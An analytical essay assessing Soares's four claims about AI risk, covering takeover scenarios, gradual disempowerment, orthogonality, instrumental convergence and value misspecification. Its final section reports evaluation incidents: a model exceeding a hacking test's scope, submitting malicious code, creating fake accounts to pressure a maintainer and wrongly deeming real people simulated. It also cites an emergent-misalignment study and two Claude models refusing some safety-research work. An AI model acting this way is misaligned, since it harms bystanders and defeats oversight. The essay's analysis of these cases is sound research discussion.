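It is still very far from a decisive strategic advantage. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and Thesis9 adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching the network. A machine trying to take over the world would also have to survive being discovered. Suppose a takeover needs five independent steps, and the machine is certain to manage the first, breaking into networks, but has only an even chance at each of the other four. It will then succeed about 6% of the time, well short of the 40% in the toy case. (The steps might not be independent, since one skill can help with several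 of them, and in that case its chances would be better.)

Defenders can use the new models too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* suggests that in largely digital domains such as computer security, threats and countermeasures could both move at the speed of AI and keep pace with each other. Countermeasures can keep pace only if defenders act promptly. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now.

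### Does skill bring power?

Grace doubts that superhuman skill would give a machine power over humanity. Like Hanson, she thinks humans owe their power mainly to the discoveries they share and accumulate. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the oceans. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. Grace therefore wouldn't expect a machine somewhat smarter than von Neumann to out-invent a whole society.

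She also argues that intelligence is only one advantage among many. People with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, an advantage that falls far short of world domination. Money, allies and a reputation for being trustworthy also matter, and AI systems may have little of any of these. They won't accumulate savings if their owners keep the proceeds of their work.

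This is a good argument against a single machine slightly above the human level, but a weaker one against what Soares had in mind, a machine much more intelligent than humans that can copy itself. A million cooperating copies would be something like a society, and Grace accepts that AI systems together as capable as a million modern civilisations probably could take over. She thinks the outcome depends on how much AI labour there is and how much of it goes into seeking power. She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but does not see how the arguments could show that it is overwhelmingly likely.

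The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more confident that people will stay in charge. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe AI as a tool that people can and should control. They divide "intelligence" into capability and power, and deny that greater capability automatically brings greater power. They predict that controlling AI will become a growing share of people's work (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025), and they expect the large economic effects to take decades. In slides with the same title, Narayanan points to the big gap between models and useful products.

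Separating capability from power is useful because Soares moves too quickly from one to the other. But the "should" in Narayanan and Kapoor's description is advice, which people don't always follow. They also consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, incoherent, and say they don't know what will follow the next stage of AI that they describe. Claim 3 is about what happens *if* people build highly intelligent machines, so slow adoption could delay that outcome by decades without making the claim false. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish expects the profit motive and the race between the United States and China to speed up adoption.

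### Are the scenarios too vague?

The anonymous reader who went through Soares's claims on LessWrong in 2024 had a simpler complaint, that stories about nanomachines and stamps are easy to imagine as long as nobody asks how the machines keep running or why no human intervenes. The reader argued that somebody would surely notice an agent making stamps and acquiring resources on a huge scale. The reader also thought that people who predict doom forget that complicated plans are less likely to work than simple ones.

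Soares could answer that one can predict a result without predicting how it will come about. For example, we can predict that a beginner will lose to a chess grandmaster without knowing the moves in advance. The reader also sets a standard of proof that is impossible to meet, asking for detailed scenarios and then saying that even the most detailed one wouldn't be convincing.

The chess analogy has a weakness. Chess players start with the same pieces, and skill is known to decide the game. A new AI system starts with almost no resources, and Grace disputes that intelligence decides who shapes the future. The critique doesn't refute the strong claim, but it is a fair objection to Soares's confidence in it, and "possibly" would have been a better answer than "a clear 'yes'".

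### Handing over the decisions

The weak claim can be true without any seizure of power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of the future gradually, with no sudden jump in capabilities and no AI system plotting against them.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't run without people. Wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI systems became better and cheaper than people at most work, a firm that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to one that let its AI decide. People would lose influence as customers and strikers as their wages shrank. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

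In relative disempowerment, the milder of two outcomes Kulveit and colleagues describe, people remain prosperous but make a shrinking share of economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many struggle to afford necessities.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that as people lose economic power, they will also find it harder to use the law to stop that loss, because companies enriched by AI will spend some of their money on influencing policy and public opinion. This is plausible but not inevitable, because governments have restrained rich industries before. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they also share the assumption that technological progress will continue uninterrupted.

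The weak claim depends only on the early part of this story. If firms and governments let AI systems make a large share of their decisions, those decisions will shape the future even if people later take some of them back. The systems only have to be competitive with humans, not much smarter, and they don't need a decisive strategic advantage.

But accepting claim 3 on these grounds weakens the case for the research that Soares was asking donors to fund. Kulveit and colleagues say aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. If a firm handed its decisions to a perfectly obedient AI, its competitors would still have to do the same.

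## Claim 4: why intelligence alone would not make AI beneficial

Soares's last claim is that highly intelligent AI systems "won't be beneficial by default". The strength of this claim depends on what "by default" means. It could mean if developers work only on making AI more capable, if they also make the ordinary commercial effort to sell products that customers trust, or even if the best researchers try as hard as they can.

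Soares argues only for the weakest version of this claim. He writes on MIRI's blog that beneficial AI requires people to solve technical problems "over and above building more powerful and general AI systems". He doesn't say that the problems are too hard, or that companies won't solve them in the normal course of business. Cars aren't safe without brakes, for example, but carmakers fit them because nobody would buy a car without them. Most disputes about AI risk today are about whether commercial effort is enough, and whether any effort could be. MIRI now holds a much stronger version of the claim than the one Soares defended in 2015.

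### The argument

The 2015 argument has four steps:

1. A sufficiently intelligent AI could work out what people want.
2. It wouldn't necessarily act on what it had worked out.
3. If it could rewrite its own goals, it would judge any change by the goals it already had.
4. A badly chosen goal would therefore persist, however intelligent the AI became.

Soares imagines a machine programmed to carry out plans that it predicts will lead to a future without cancer. The shortest path might involve kidnapping people for experiments. The machine could know that its makers would be horrified, but their horror would affect its plans only if it changed the chance of a cure. It would also reject a kinder goal, because it would predict that adopting one would delay the cure.

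The second step relies on the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states this as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about pain in the usual way except that he never minds pain on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild discomfort on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at planning his life around it.

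The thesis is about which minds are possible, so it can't show which ones people are likely to build. Bostrom did think it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach, than one with human-like values. That was plausible when people expected to write goals in code, but it is much less obvious for a model trained on human writing, which learns a good deal about human concerns along with the language.

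The third step is goal preservation. The mathematician Olle Häggström explains the mechanism in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). Suppose a machine that maximises paperclips evaluates whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, because maximising paperclips is still its goal when it makes the comparison. Keeping that goal will usually produce more.

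There are exceptions. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that threatens to destroy the machine and every paperclip it finds, but promises to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the machine adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. Switching would then produce more paperclips, so the machine switches. Bostrom adds that an agent might change its goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain. But people could use these exceptions only if they had a lot of power over the machine or could see clearly what its goals were.

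Soares also says that the cancer machine would resist attempts to alter it, because those attempts would slow it down. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that many intelligent agents will probably pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, because these are useful for so many final goals.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to inferring that agents will pursue something because it would be useful to them. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Predicting a catastrophe requires showing that machines would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and he thinks the leading arguments don't show this. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents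 pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but warns that the idea may predict little, because one can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing the agent's goals. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which is the situation Soares worried about under claim 3.

Thorstad is right that the cancer machine is a poor forecast, because it has a single goal. A machine that also gave consent a fair amount of weight would leave people alone. But somebody would have to make sure that it did, which is all that claim 4 means in its weakest version.

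### Would a smarter machine be kinder?

The sceptic in Soares's essay argues that humans have become more peaceful and tolerant as they have become smarter, so machines will too. Soares replies that no "spark of compassion" appears once a computer passes some level of capability. The human trend, if it is real, is weak evidence about machines. People already had some compassion, which education or prosperity may have extended to more strangers, but a machine might have none to begin with.

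A better version of the objection appeals to moral truth. If killing everyone for paperclips is objectively wrong, a superintelligent machine might discover this and stop. Häggström points out that this requires that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that discovering them compels the agent to act accordingly. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Someone who gave each a 50% chance, assuming the previous ones held, would give all three together a one in eight chance.

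Even then, people might not be safe. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which pleasure turns out to be all that matters morally. A machine that acted on this would convert all the matter it could, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, because brains are not very efficient at producing it. Bostrom proposed a compromise in which the machine would leave the Milky Way to people.

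### Two meanings of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon say they think the standard argument for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. In their view, the premise that superintelligent AI would escape human control requires general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. The other premise, the orthogonality thesis, is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at reaching goals that somebody else has set. If the premises use different senses of "intelligence", the conclusion doesn't follow.

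Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide that a battle isn't worth winning. They then imagine a vastly improved Go program. People who worry about AI expect it to realise that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but never that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to expect the first realisation and rule out the second.

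Häggström replies that the program can consider the second thought and reject it. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because part of intelligence is avoiding false beliefs. If "important" means "important for winning at Go", it is false that anything is more important than winning. One could add that the general gives up the battle to win the war, so she too is serving a further goal.

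Soares's argument holds up better than the one Müller and Cannon attack. He says under claim 2 that by "intelligence" he means problem-solving ability, and he keeps to this meaning under claim 4. He also allows the machine to inspect its own goals and decide whether to keep them, but he assumes that it has a settled goal to decide by. People often have many vague aims instead, and revise some in the light of others. A machine built that way might reason its way to better values, or to worse ones. Häggström admits that his own reply is somewhat circular here, since it presupposes that stable final goals are possible.

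Müller and Cannon concede that their result may be wrong, and that purely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly, which is enough to support claim 4.

### Grace's doubts about goals

In her list of counterarguments, Grace questions how strongly AI systems will pursue goals. The dangerous kind of agent is a utility maximiser, which always does whatever scores highest on one fixed measure. She describes a range of systems, from an ordinary thermostat to one that would build a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees. Many useful systems could fall in between, tending to bring about some result without seizing every opportunity to do so. For example, an AI that worked to make Walmart profitable could plan and forecast without considering nanotechnology that manipulates people's brains.

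Grace expects the market to favour such systems, because customers who can't say exactly what they want would be harmed by a machine that maximised what they said. Her argument is sensible, though she notes that customers will care less about side effects that harm other people.

Grace also doubts that small errors in a machine's values would be fatal. People differ in their values, and an AI within the human range might be no worse than putting some other person in charge. Yudkowsky had argued that value is fragile by removing a whole component, such as boredom, and describing the dreary future that followed. Grace compares this to leaving the nose off a face, which a child drawing from memory might do but AI systems trained on photographs almost never do.

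The comparison with faces is good evidence about copying but weaker evidence about maximising. A program that draws typical faces isn't searching for the face that scores highest on some learned standard, and such a search is good at finding the standard's flaws. In the 2017 talk on MIRI's website, Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that if an objective leaves out something people care about, a system that optimises the objective will often push the missing thing to an extreme. Grace's two doubts are therefore strongest together, because small errors matter much less if the machine isn't a strong maximiser.

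She makes one large exception for the possibility that training accidentally produces a system that only pretends to have the intended values, since its real values could then be almost anything. She also says it is still important to train AI systems to have human values, so she agrees with the weakest version of claim 4.

### Goals that nobody wrote

Soares writes that computers "do exactly what you programmed them to do". For a modern language model, this is true only in a trivial sense. Engineers write a program that adjusts billions of numbers in a neural network, and the computer runs that program exactly as written. But nobody writes the resulting behaviour, and no line of code contains a goal that someone could read and correct. "If you want compassion, you have to program it in" is therefore out of date as engineering advice. Developers now train a model to be compassionate and then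 have to check whether the training worked.

In a 2017 talk, Soares gave a version of the argument that fits trained systems. He said natural selection optimised human brains for a single goal, spreading genes, but humans ended up valuing love, beauty and good food, which were linked to having descendants on the savanna. Now that people have birth control, they pursue many of these things without having descendants. Similarly, an AI's goals could match its developers' goals closely in training, then diverge sharply when it meets new situations or has more options.

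He also explained why the AI wouldn't correct the mismatch itself. A system has a reason to fix false beliefs about the world, because they make it do worse by its own standards, but it lacks that reason to fix the wrong goals. More capability should therefore improve its understanding without necessarily improving its goals.

This is a better argument than the one in the essay, because it doesn't assume that a programmer would give the AI "cure cancer" as its only goal. But the analogy with evolution is limited. Developers can test a model in thousands of situations and retrain it when they see a failure, whereas natural selection couldn't examine people's plans and adjust their brains before contraception arrived. Testing and retraining still don't help with failures that developers can't see.

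Thorstad doubts that the known examples extend to advanced systems. In one, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He thinks a model trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge is much less likely to make that sort of mistake.

### Barnett and the broom

In the same talk, Soares uses the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. The broom gets a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Mickey's own preferences would also include −10 if the workshop floods, −1,000,000 if someone dies, and many other terms. Even the limited goal of filling one cauldron gives the broom no reason to stop, because if it is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, it can pour in more water to become slightly surer.

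Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that language models have made part of this problem much easier. MIRI had considered it hard to specify human values in a form that a machine could use. When asked, GPT-4 can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, and a developer could in principle use its answers to fill in the terms that Mickey left out. Barnett concludes that MIRI should now consider alignment somewhat easier than it did before. The anonymous critic of the four claims on LessWrong similarly objected in 2024 that GPT-4 was already useful.

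MIRI's defenders reply that they never expected AI to misunderstand human values, only not to care about them. The 2015 essay supports them, since it begins by granting that a sufficiently intelligent machine could figure out our intentions. Barnett accepts this. He distinguishes between writing down what people value and getting an AI to pursue it, and cites MIRI's publications to show that MIRI once considered both hard.

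Barnett has the better case on the history. The broom is a story about a badly written objective, and Soares called it "pretty realistic". Rob Bensinger of MIRI has also acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to handle language so well so early. The timing matters because developers can now use a model's understanding of human values while they train it, before it is powerful enough to be very dangerous. This supports the view that commercial effort might be enough, but it doesn't refute the essay, because someone still has to do the training.

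Barnett also says that GPT-4 generally *does* what people intend, as well as understanding it. Thorstad reports something similar. He told GPT-4o to imagine being superintelligent with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sound moral reasons. But the case was imaginary, and a model's answer to such a question may be a poor guide to how it acts when it has a task to finish.

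### What trained models do

In July 2026 UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that involved retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access on and some safety filters off, to learn what they can do. In 9 of the 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, though no harm resulted.

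AISI then replayed the scenario in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that the model often attacked even when, asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. It frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people were simulated. Models from other companies showed similar but less pronounced results.

This is close to the second step of Soares's argument, that an AI can know what people want and still not act on it. It also slightly resembles the cancer machine, since the model pursued its assigned task at the expense of bystanders. It is not evidence of a secret long-term goal, and most of the original runs involved no such behaviour. But it does show that GPT-4o's answer to Thorstad should give us little reassurance.

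An earlier experiment supports the 2017 argument that training can produce aims its designers didn't choose. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a selection of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some of these answers said that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. They chose the bad examples deliberately, so ordinary training needn't have the same effect. Good conduct learned from narrow examples might also spread this widely.

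Other evidence is encouraging. Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while acting as coding assistants in a simulated AI lab (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). The researchers found no confirmed cases of sabotage, although two Claude models often refused to help with some of the work.

In its assessment of other cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning it saw in Mythos 5, but it found that such reasoning has become less common across its models over time. It thinks changes in training explain the decline, and offers some evidence. If that is right, a company can reduce at least the misbehaviour it knows about.

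Anthropic also admitted that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment as severe as Mythos 5 later showed. It has since added tests for that behaviour, which should help it catch the same problem again but may not reveal a different one.

Simulated tests are also hard to interpret. A developer might excuse a model's misbehaviour in one on the grounds that the model thought nobody real was involved. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such misbehaviour as important evidence of misalignment anyway. This is sound advice, because in the original incident Mythos 5 also reasoned that its targets were simulated, when they were real people.
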